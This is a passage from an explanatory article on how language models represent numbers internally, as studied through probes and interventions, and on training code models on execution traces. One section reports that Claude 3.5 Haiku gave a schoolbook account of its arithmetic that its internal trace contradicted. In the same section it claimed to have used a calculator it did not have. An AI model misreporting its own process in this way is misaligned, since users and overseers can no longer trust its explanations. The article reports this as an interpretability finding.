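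Putting a whole number in one token also reduces the computation a model can use to produce an answer. Models that split numbers into single digits or groups of three digits calculated the mean of a list better than those using single-token methods. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the extra passes, which let a model work out its answer one token at a time. They tested BitTokens only in small models, and a large model would also need reliable ways to recognise numbers in text and choose how many digits to write.

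Single-token answers also make some credences impossible to express. Suppose a model is to give 199 and 200 a probability of 50% each. An ordinary model can split the first digit evenly between 1 and 2, and after writing the 1, it can give two nines a probability near 100%. FoNE predicts all the digits at once, so it can give 50% to each of the two candidates in every position, but it cannot express that a 1 goes with two nines and a 2 with two zeros. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 199 only 12.5%, and 299 gets the same 12.5% when it should get none. BitTokens have the same limitation, because they predict each bit separately.

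## How numbers are represented and added inside language models

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of what it has computed about a number. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also examine the intermediate values it computes.

A language model represents each token as a long list of values. The list starts as the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then adds to the list using attention modules, which bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

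### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read one fact from these values. To find out whether a model's values contain the last digit of a number, they record the values for several hundred numbers and fit a simple formula that predicts the digit. They then test the formula on new numbers. If it is right much more than 10% of the time, the values contain information about the digit in a form that is easy to read.

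The model may not use this information, so researchers also change the values and check how the answer changes. In activation patching, for example, they can run a model on 21 + 17 but replace some of its values with those from a run on 36 + 59. If the probability of 95 then rises, the replaced values carried information the model uses. Researchers can also switch off part of the model and see which answers go wrong.

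### Slow waves for size and fast waves for residues

Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. Then they applied its final scoring step to the values after each layer to see what it would have answered at that point. Between layers 20 and 30, its answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

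For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, and another raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, like the correct answer, 108. Most of the MLPs also raised the scores of numbers close to 108. Fourier analysis splits such a list of scores into waves of different periods, and a few of these waves accounted for most of the pattern in the scores.

Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, encode residues. A wave with period 2 can peak at every even number, and one with period 10 at 98, 108, 118 and so on. Slow waves encode size. One with a period of 520 has a single broad peak near the answer, 108, but the peak is too flat to identify the exact number, since the wave is less than 1% below its maximum at 118. Adding the five strongest waves gives a clear peak at 108.

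Zhou and colleagues filtered out these waves to test whether the model needs them. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards, with "fast" meaning waves with periods up to about 10.

| Filtered components | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention modules | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs supply most of the information about size, while the attention modules matter more for residues. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention modules, its errors were smaller than 6.

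The log loss after filtering hints at the model's probabilities. If it is in the usual natural-log units, the loss with all slow waves removed equals that of spreading probability evenly over 59 numbers. A reasoner who knew only the last digit would do about as well, because about 52 of the numbers up to 520 end in any given digit. With all fast waves removed instead, the loss equals that of an even spread over six or seven numbers. The filtered model's uncertainty therefore seems appropriate, although an average loss cannot show that its probabilities were calibrated.

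A model that is confident of a number's residues but not of its size should spread its probability over numbers such as 98, 108 and 118, which are at the same point on every fast wave. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of error in other models too. Wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 87% for PaLM-2 and all cases for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

GPT-2 XL had learned these waves from ordinary text. When the researchers trained the same network on addition alone, it developed no strong fast waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy and often gave answers that were off by one. A smaller network reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with embeddings from a pretrained model.

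### Adding angles on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a formula for how models represent a number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the values for a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)],

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of constants that fits these nine terms to the model's much longer list of values. As in FoNE, each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. The first term grows steadily with a. Together with one circle it traces a helix, like the thread of a screw, so the authors call the whole structure a generalised helix.

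On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. The table shows this for 36 + 59, with angles measured in turns and whole turns dropped.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | Last two digits are 95 |

In principle, the circle with period 100 gives the last two digits by itself, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

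In GPT-J, attention modules mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers' helices to the final token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores. To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in values calculated from the helix formula instead of the model's own values for a number. For addition, this raised the right answer's score 86% as much as patching in the model's own values did. A description of the same size with no prescribed shape raised it 74% as much. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

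The formula did less well on multiplying a number by 1.5, at 66% compared with 85% for the description without a prescribed shape. Models may therefore use some other structure for multiplication. Even for addition, one step is missing from the account. The researchers suspect that the MLPs combine angles with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but they could not isolate this calculation in the model.

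### Two pathways to 95

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and published the results in 2025 in the company's online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and mapped which features influenced which others.

The model computed the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. On one pathway, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

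The last-digit pathway works like a memorised addition table and does not have to carry into the tens column. The size estimate supplies the tens digit, so it must be precise enough to distinguish 95 from 85 and 105. If it were not, the model should divide its credence among these numbers, and any wrong answer would be off by a multiple of 10.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature to calculate.

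When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it gave the schoolbook explanation that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace showed nothing like this. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. When the model answers directly, its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how much of the calculation it has done.

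When the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace suggested that it had guessed. For the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it really had found the square root of 64.

### Rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. They studied individual neurons, the smallest units of the MLPs, in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models doing addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

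One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for the model to do most of its arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons fitted a rule the researchers could describe. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it.

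Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The model usually still answers correctly without one rule because several others support the same answer.

These rules combine by adding to tokens' scores, and adding x to a token's score multiplies its odds relative to any other token by e^x. Suppose a model gives 157 and 158 a probability of 50% each, and one neuron then adds 2 to the scores of all even numbers. The odds in favour of 158 rise to e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. If a second neuron adds another 2 for the same reason, the probability rises to 98%, although the second neuron provides no new evidence. Adding the scores treats the rules as independent evidence, so a model that does this will be overconfident where its rules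 overlap, unless training has reduced their weights to allow for it.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but those rules together gave the right answer slightly less support. Its mistakes therefore came mainly from weak support for the right answer, not from a shortage of applicable rules.

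### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the models' mistakes. When the correct sum is 833, as for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, wrong answers such as 633 and 823 are more likely than closer ones such as 831 and 834. If a model handled numbers as quantities with a little noise, its wrong answers would mostly be close to the correct one. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and often not the last one.

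The researchers then trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using numbers up to 2,000. Each probe read one digit of a number from its position on a circle, with the ten possible digits equally spaced. Together, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other number bases, accuracy was below 20%. A probe that read the whole number from one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

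They also tried to change a digit by moving the model's values to the opposite side of that digit's circle, which should add 5 to the digit and drop any carry. With the prompt "375 + 0 =", changing the tens digit this way should give 325. Llama gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An earlier method that treats the number as a position on a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably has other copies of the number that the change did not alter.

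### Where the accounts conflict

Levy and Geva may have failed to read the whole number because their probe had to distinguish neighbouring numbers only 0.18 degrees apart on a circle with 2,000 positions. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe that combines many waves, and recovered whole numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly from the embeddings of most models they tested. The test numbers were not in the probe's training data, and the probe scored zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings.

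The digit circles and the helix are also hard to tell apart. On a helix, the numbers 50 to 59 lie between 0.50 and 0.59 of a turn around the circle with period 100. A probe that rotates this circle back by 0.045 of a turn puts them between 0.455 and 0.545, which all round to 0.5, the position for a tens digit of 5. The probe can therefore read the tens digit perfectly even if the model has no separate circle for it. The intervention does not distinguish the two either, because moving to the opposite side of the same circle adds 50 without carrying into the hundreds. This turns 375 into 325, changing only the tens digit.

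A more serious conflict is between Kantamneni and Tegmark, who think models add by a definite algorithm, and Nikankin and colleagues, who think they do not. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. Their observations are largely compatible, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a wave with period 10, and one that responds to a range of results could be following a wave with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that formulas built from such waves reproduced about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism.

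In Anthropic's account, which lies between the two, the model combines rough estimates with a memorised table to get an exact answer. No later work has fully reconciled these accounts. That would require finding the missing step where the model adds the angles, or showing that separate rules produce the same result.

Models may also differ in how they represent numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that all the models it compared shared the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. But Kadlčík and colleagues found hardly any wave pattern in OLMo 2 32B, although it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Accurate addition therefore does not require waves in the embeddings.

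### Which facts a model has at hand

In all of these accounts, a model has some facts about a sum before it has the whole answer, typically the sum's approximate size, whether it is odd, and its last digit. These are also the facts a person could find with little work.

Models do not always use the information they are given. Llama 2 received the last digits of 592 and 392 as separate tokens, but still gave a low probability to the correct last digit of the numbers' product.

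Whether a number is prime depends on its residues, and models may not represent all the residues needed. *Convergent Evolution* tested how well probes could read residues from the number embeddings of a 300-million-parameter transformer trained on ordinary text. Converted to accuracy, the results were 98% for odd or even, 87% for the last digit and 51% for the residue modulo 4, where guessing would give 25%. For residues modulo 3, 7 and 9, the probes did little better than chance. In models with up to 671 billion parameters, probes for residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

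Our use of base 10 seems to cause this. In transformers trained on addition in base 15, the probes could read residues modulo 3, 5 and 15 perfectly.

A model that can use only the last digit to judge whether 10461 and 10463 are prime should give both a probability of about 27%, although 10461 is a multiple of 3. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did about as well on primes as a rule that uses only the last digit, which is consistent with the model using only that digit but does not confirm it. A large model could work out the residue modulo 3 in its later layers, where the embedding probes would not detect it.

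A probe can recover the number 371 from an embedding even though its residue modulo 7 is hard to read there. The number determines the residue, but the residue still has to be calculated, just as someone who reads 371 on a page has to divide by 7 to find that it is 7 × 53.

Kadlčík and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3 1B tended to give their answers to additions and subtractions lower probabilities when the answers were wrong. They also found that the wave probe misread four numbers in Llama 3 1B: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting the embeddings of these numbers to fit the pattern of the others reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%, so an irregular embedding can be one source of mistakes.

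### What probes cannot establish

A successful probe does not show that a model uses the information the probe decodes. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compared two groups of text-embedding models. Numbers were easier to decode from the group that did worse at finding the text with the right number.

A wave pattern is even weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer, but a probe could not read the last digit from it.

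A probe can fail even when the model has the information. In the 300-million-parameter transformer, a probe for the last digit was right 87% of the time, but one for the residue modulo 5 was right only 71% of the time, even though the last digit determines that residue. The information must have been there in a form that this kind of probe could not read directly, probably because digits such as 2 and 7 have the same residue but lie on opposite sides of a circle with period 10, so a simple boundary cannot group them together.

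No well-known study appears to have probed a large language model for primality. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) comes closest. It plots a small transformer's number embeddings, coloured by properties such as primality and number of divisors. However, that model was trained on remainders of powers, and a plot is a weaker test than a probe.

A probe for primality would need careful controls. Only 168 of the numbers from 0 to 999 are prime, so a probe that labelled every number composite would be right 83% of the time. A fairer test would use only numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, of which 41.5% are prime. Even then, success might mean only that the model had memorised lists of small primes. Larger numbers that rarely appear in text would make a better test, especially with a check on whether the probe treats multiples of 3 differently from other composites.

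A probe also does not measure the model's credence. If a probe gives a 90% chance that a sum ends in 5, that figure depends on how the researchers trained the probe, and the model may give answers ending in 5 a total probability of 50%. Most of the patching experiments also used only problems that the models had answered correctly, so they reveal little about what happens when a model is unsure. A tester could take sums that a model gets wrong and try to read the last digit of the correct answer with a probe. If the probe succeeds but the model gives most of its probability to numbers with other last digits, the model represents the correct digit but fails to use it in its answer.

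## Training language models on execution traces

An execution trace records a program's variable values, line by line, as it runs. Ordinary training text contains a lot of code but few traces. Meta's *CWM* argues that a model which learns code only as text learns more about how programs look than about what they do. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere have therefore trained models to predict traces.

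### A five-line program and its trace

This function adds up squares and returns the remainder after division by 7:

```
def f(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        total += i * i
    return total % 7
```

The table shows its trace for n = 3, in a simplified version of Code World Model's format. Each row gives the variables that have just changed and the line that runs next.

| | Changed variables | Next line |
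|---|---|---|
| Given | n = 3 | def f(n): |
| Predicted | – | total = 0 |
| Predicted | total = 0 | for i in range(n): |
| Predicted | i = 0 | total += i * i |
| Predicted | – | for i in range(n): |
| Predicted | i = 1 | total += i * i |
| Predicted | total = 1 | for i in range(n): |
| Predicted | i = 2 | total += i * i |
| Predicted | total = 5 | for i in range(n): |
| Predicted | – | return total % 7 |
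| Predicted | returns 5 | |

The model is given the program and the first row and must predict the rest. Training on outputs alone would give it one value to learn from this run, the final 5. The trace gives it something to learn at every row, and computing each row from the rows above takes at most one multiplication and one addition.

The drawback is the length of the trace, which is about 2,000 rows for n = 1,000. Code World Model's traces average about 23 tokens per row on CRUXEval, a test of short Python functions, so at that rate the model would write about 46,000 tokens to find one digit.

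### From toy programs to scratchpads

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained neural networks to predict the outputs of synthetic programs. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* notes that work from this period mostly used toy or restricted programs. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had language models write down a program's variables after each line, then give the return value. This written working, which they called a scratchpad, gave better results than asking for the return value directly.

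NExT, a 2024 system, put traces in the model's input as notes on the code and trained the model to use them to repair programs. To keep the notes short, it listed only the variables that changed and showed only the first two iterations and the last one of each loop. SemCoder, also from 2024, was trained on ordinary-language explanations of program runs. According to Wang and colleagues, this improved both the code it wrote and its predictions about what code does.

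### How Meta trained Code World Model

Code World Model (CWM), which Meta released in September 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Its creators traced more than 120 million Python functions on automatically generated inputs. They added 70,000 traces of solutions to programming-contest problems, including incorrect solutions, and traces of the tests in real software projects. Another model then rewrote many of the traces in ordinary language. CWM's creators discarded rewritten traces that ended in the wrong output, which left 75 million.

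CWM also learned from three million records of AI agents trying to fix bugs in real projects. These records include the output of the agents' commands. The researchers kept the failed attempts because they wanted the model to learn how the computer responds to commands, whether or not the agent succeeds.

CWM was trained in four stages. It first learned from 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. It then trained on another 5 trillion tokens, 30% of them from traces and agent records, in a stage the researchers call mid-training. The third stage used 100 billion tokens of worked examples, and the fourth was reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to programming, software repair and mathematics problems.

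On CRUXEval, about 97% of the variable states and lines in CWM's traces exactly matched the real ones. Its final outputs were right 87.7% of the time when it wrote a full trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. The full traces averaged 497 tokens and the ordinary reasoning averaged 1,164.

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 87.3% with traces and 83.3% with written reasoning in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning then raised the score for ordinary reasoning by 11 points and left the score for traces almost unchanged. This makes sense if the model practised only ordinary reasoning in that stage.

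### Better predictions, no better repairs

To find out what each kind of data contributed, Meta's researchers trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, that differed only in the last trillion of their 7 trillion training tokens. They tested the models on CRUXEval, where a model must predict a function's output or find an input that produces a given output. After training the models further, they also tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a model must fix by editing a project's code.

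| Special material in the last trillion tokens | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points but barely changed software repair, which fell from 18.6% to 18.4%. That drop is one issue in 500, so it isn't evidence of harm. A test of this size could also miss a real gain of two or three points.

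A model can therefore become much better at predicting what a short function returns without becoming noticeably better at fixing large projects. This may be because repair depends mostly on other skills, such as finding the faulty file, or because a model working on SWE-bench can run the code and so has less need to predict what it will do. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues draw only the cautious conclusion that researchers should measure execution prediction separately from agents' performance.

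### Keeping only the current state

In an ordinary scratchpad, the text grows with every line the program executes. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* introduced a dynamic scratchpad, in which the model sees only the program and its current state. At each step, the model predicts the next state, which replaces the old one, so the text stays about the same length however long the program runs.

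The current state must then contain everything the model could have looked up in the history. Suppose a loop goes through the letters a, b, a. If the state records only that the current letter is "a", the model can't determine whether the loop is about to continue or finish. The researchers therefore added a count of the iterations so far to the state.

They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on traces of about 300,000 functions. On CRUXEval, the dynamic scratchpad got 73.3% of outputs right, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary scratchpad and 79.7% for a compact one, which lists only the variables that change. Much of the dynamic scratchpad's deficit came from indexing strings. Without the history of earlier steps, a model has to count from the start of the string each time instead of continuing from the last character it looked at.

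Longer runs reversed the ranking. The researchers tested nine inputs, from below 20 to 3,038, on two programs. One counts the steps a number takes to reach 1 in the Collatz sequence, and the other simulates a binary counter.

| Method | Collatz steps | Binary counter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Full scratchpad | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Compact scratchpad | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Dynamic scratchpad | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

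On the largest binary-counter input, the dynamic version made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. A model must average no more than about one error in 20,000 steps to have an even chance of doing this. Yet the same model got 3.7% of individual states wrong on CRUXEval, and at that rate it would get through 100 steps without an error only 2% of the time.

The two results are compatible because error rates differ between programs. A binary counter repeats a few simple operations, and a model that has mastered them can continue without error for a very long time. But the tests used only nine inputs per program, which is too few to give a reliable error rate.

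### Jumping ahead

Writing out an execution trace helps a model when it can do so before answering. Training on traces might also improve the answers it gives without writing one, by teaching it to carry out several steps internally.

CWM's results give little sign of this. When the researchers asked it for a CRUXEval output in a single step, it was right 66.6% of the time in the usual question format and 58.1% in its trace format, compared with 87.7% for full traces. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* tested the effect of training more directly, by adding different material to a small set of programming examples. Llama's score on CRUXEval outputs, apparently for direct answers, rose from 36.4% to 38.8% with 10% compact traces and to 41.8% with 10% direct examples of inputs and outputs. The gain from traces is small enough to be due to chance.

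Direct answers improve much more when the training itself includes jumps. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and inspect its variables. Programmers can then run one line, run a whole function call at once, or continue to a chosen line. They took traces like CWM's, picked such commands at random, and trained models to predict the program's state after each command. A jump might cover one line or hundreds, and the model has to give the result without writing the states in between.

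After 50 billion tokens of this training, CWM correctly predicted 77.9% of CRUXEval outputs in a single jump, and 83.2% when the prompt also specified the line that returns the answer. This is close to its earlier score with full traces. A much smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch, reached 48.0% and 57.7%.

CRUXEval functions typically execute only about ten lines, so these jumps are short. Accuracy fell as the models skipped a larger share of a program's states, and it fell faster for the small model. We would expect this of a model with a fixed number of layers. To predict f(1000) in one step, such a model would have to skip about 2,000 rows, which is feasible only if it finds a shortcut such as the repeating pattern of remainders.

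Beck and colleagues also trained the models to work backwards from a result to an input, a task that can have several right answers. If f(n) returned 5, n could be 3, 10, 17 or any other number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. Even a reasoner with unlimited computation should spread its credence over these values, whereas a forward prediction has one correct answer. On CRUXEval, the larger model succeeded 66.5% of the time in finding an input that gave the required output.

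### Where written traces fail

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, examined the errors CWM makes when it writes traces. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, CWM got 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs right and ran out of tokens on 0.8%. On longer-running programs from HumanEval, it ran out of tokens almost as often as it gave a wrong answer (4.1% compared with 4.5%).

The correct output was a string in 46% of CRUXEval problems but in 73% of the ones CWM got wrong. CWM was therefore wrong on about 23% of string outputs and 7% of the others. A model that gave every trace an 85% chance of being right would be calibrated on the whole test, but it could do better by giving about 77% to strings and 93% to everything else.

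Rahmani nested simple functions to separate the effects of data type and program structure. With five nested functions on numbers, lists and other non-string data, CWM got all 70 test cases right. With string functions, it got 75% right at a depth of two and 25% at a depth of five. It got 95% right on these string functions individually, so if its errors were independent, it would have got 79% right at a depth of five.

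Rahmani attributes the difference to tokenization. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but in "a-.-.b" its characters fall into different tokens, so a model cannot find the separator by matching its token. Each string operation can also change how the whole string divides into tokens. This explanation fits the errors well, but testing it directly would mean comparing models that differ only in how they split text.

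Another experiment tested CWM on programs of up to 128 lines, each of which rearranged the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because it predicted the wrong next line, which made every later state wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 lines, which corresponds to about one error in every 1,200 updates.

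Beck and colleagues found the opposite pattern in ordinary functions, where models predicted the next line reliably and made most of their errors in the variables' values. The difference is probably due to the programs, since lines in an ordinary function usually look different from one another, while it is easy to lose track of the current line in a list of 128 similar rearrangements. The correct next line in Rahmani's programs is just the next one on the page, so failing to predict it has little to do with understanding code.

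One wrong line in a trace can make every later line wrong, so the number of wrong lines is a poor measure of how many mistakes the model made. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* therefore marks the first statement where the model's reasoning differs from the program's actual execution.

### Carrying over to other programs and tasks

The programs in CRUXEval were new to these models, so the gains do not come only from memorising outputs. But the CRUXEval programs are short Python functions, like most of the training programs. CWM got 94.4% of outputs right on unseen functions from its own training source and 88.0% on CRUXEval.

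A sharper test would change the rules of the language, for instance by making + mean subtraction, which made other models perform much worse. Trace training should reduce this drop if it teaches a model to apply the rules it is given, but could increase it if it mainly teaches how Python usually behaves.

Training on traces might also help a model decide whether a program halts. CWM and Qwen3 did equally well at this after long reasoning, but when they answered directly, CWM was right 37% of the time and Qwen3 49%. Always answering "halts" would have scored 50%. A claim that a program runs forever counted as correct only if the model also named an input on which it did so, which lowered both models' scores. Still, CWM's training on traces, all of them finite, gave it no visible advantage.

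Evidence is mixed on whether training on traces helps models write code. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, adding compact traces raised Llama's score on HumanEval from 56.7% to 58.5%, but adding traces in the dynamic format lowered it to 53.7%. The researchers saw no conclusive benefit. Rahmani cites three other studies from 2025 with doubtful or mixed results, including one in which traces of human-written functions could make models worse.

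Models may need to use their predictions explicitly to write better code. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models to predict what programs do, including their own. The models then used these predictions to choose between several solutions to a contest problem, or to find and fix mistakes, without running the code. This consistently improved their solutions, and the gap between simulated and real execution was relatively small. The result is compatible with Meta's experiment, in which the models were trained on traces but not told to check their repairs by simulating them.

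### Confidence after trace training

The evidence on calibration is indirect. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, a version of the dynamic scratchpad that looked up to ten lines ahead became less accurate and, on average, less confident the further it looked. This does not show that its probabilities match how often it is correct, although the researchers describe the result as calibration.

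The same model's confidence often led it to choose wrong predictions when it could make the right ones. At each point it took the jump it was most confident about. On CRUXEval this reduced the average number of predictions from 8.3 to 2.9, but accuracy was 60.8%, against 73.3% for the version that always moved one line at a time. On the binary counter, the jumping model got only one of the nine inputs right, although a search that could compare its predictions with the real run found a correct route for all nine.

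Training on execution traces usually uses the same loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory therefore gives some reason to expect good calibration on single steps, but not on the result of a long trace.

Meta trained some of its smaller models with traces and others without, so a tester could ask both kinds for f(n) at random limits and compare the calibration of their direct answers. Trace training might improve accuracy and leave calibration unchanged, or it might make a model as confident in its direct answers as it has learned to be in single steps.

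### Why not just run the program?

Simulating a program with a language model seems pointless when the program is ready to run. An ordinary interpreter runs f(1000) in well under a second without mistakes, while CWM might need 46,000 tokens and could still get the answer wrong.

Beck and colleagues reply that many programs are not ready to run, as they may be unfinished or depend on unavailable software or services. A simulated debugger can also start from any state a programmer describes and suggest earlier states that might have led to it, whereas a conventional debugger has to run the program forwards before it can step back through it. Wang and colleagues add that Python lacks mature tools for finding which inputs would make a program follow a given path, a task that running the program once does not solve.

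These are good reasons to study simulation, but they apply to a minority of the questions a programmer asks. When the code can be run, a model with access to an interpreter should normally use it. The model still has to decide when a call is worthwhile, the same choice Savage's bettor faced with the digit of pi. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as making a call, the model should run the program whenever its credence in its answer is below 99%. A model that gives 99.9% to answers that are often wrong will skip the interpreter in some of the cases where running the program would help most.
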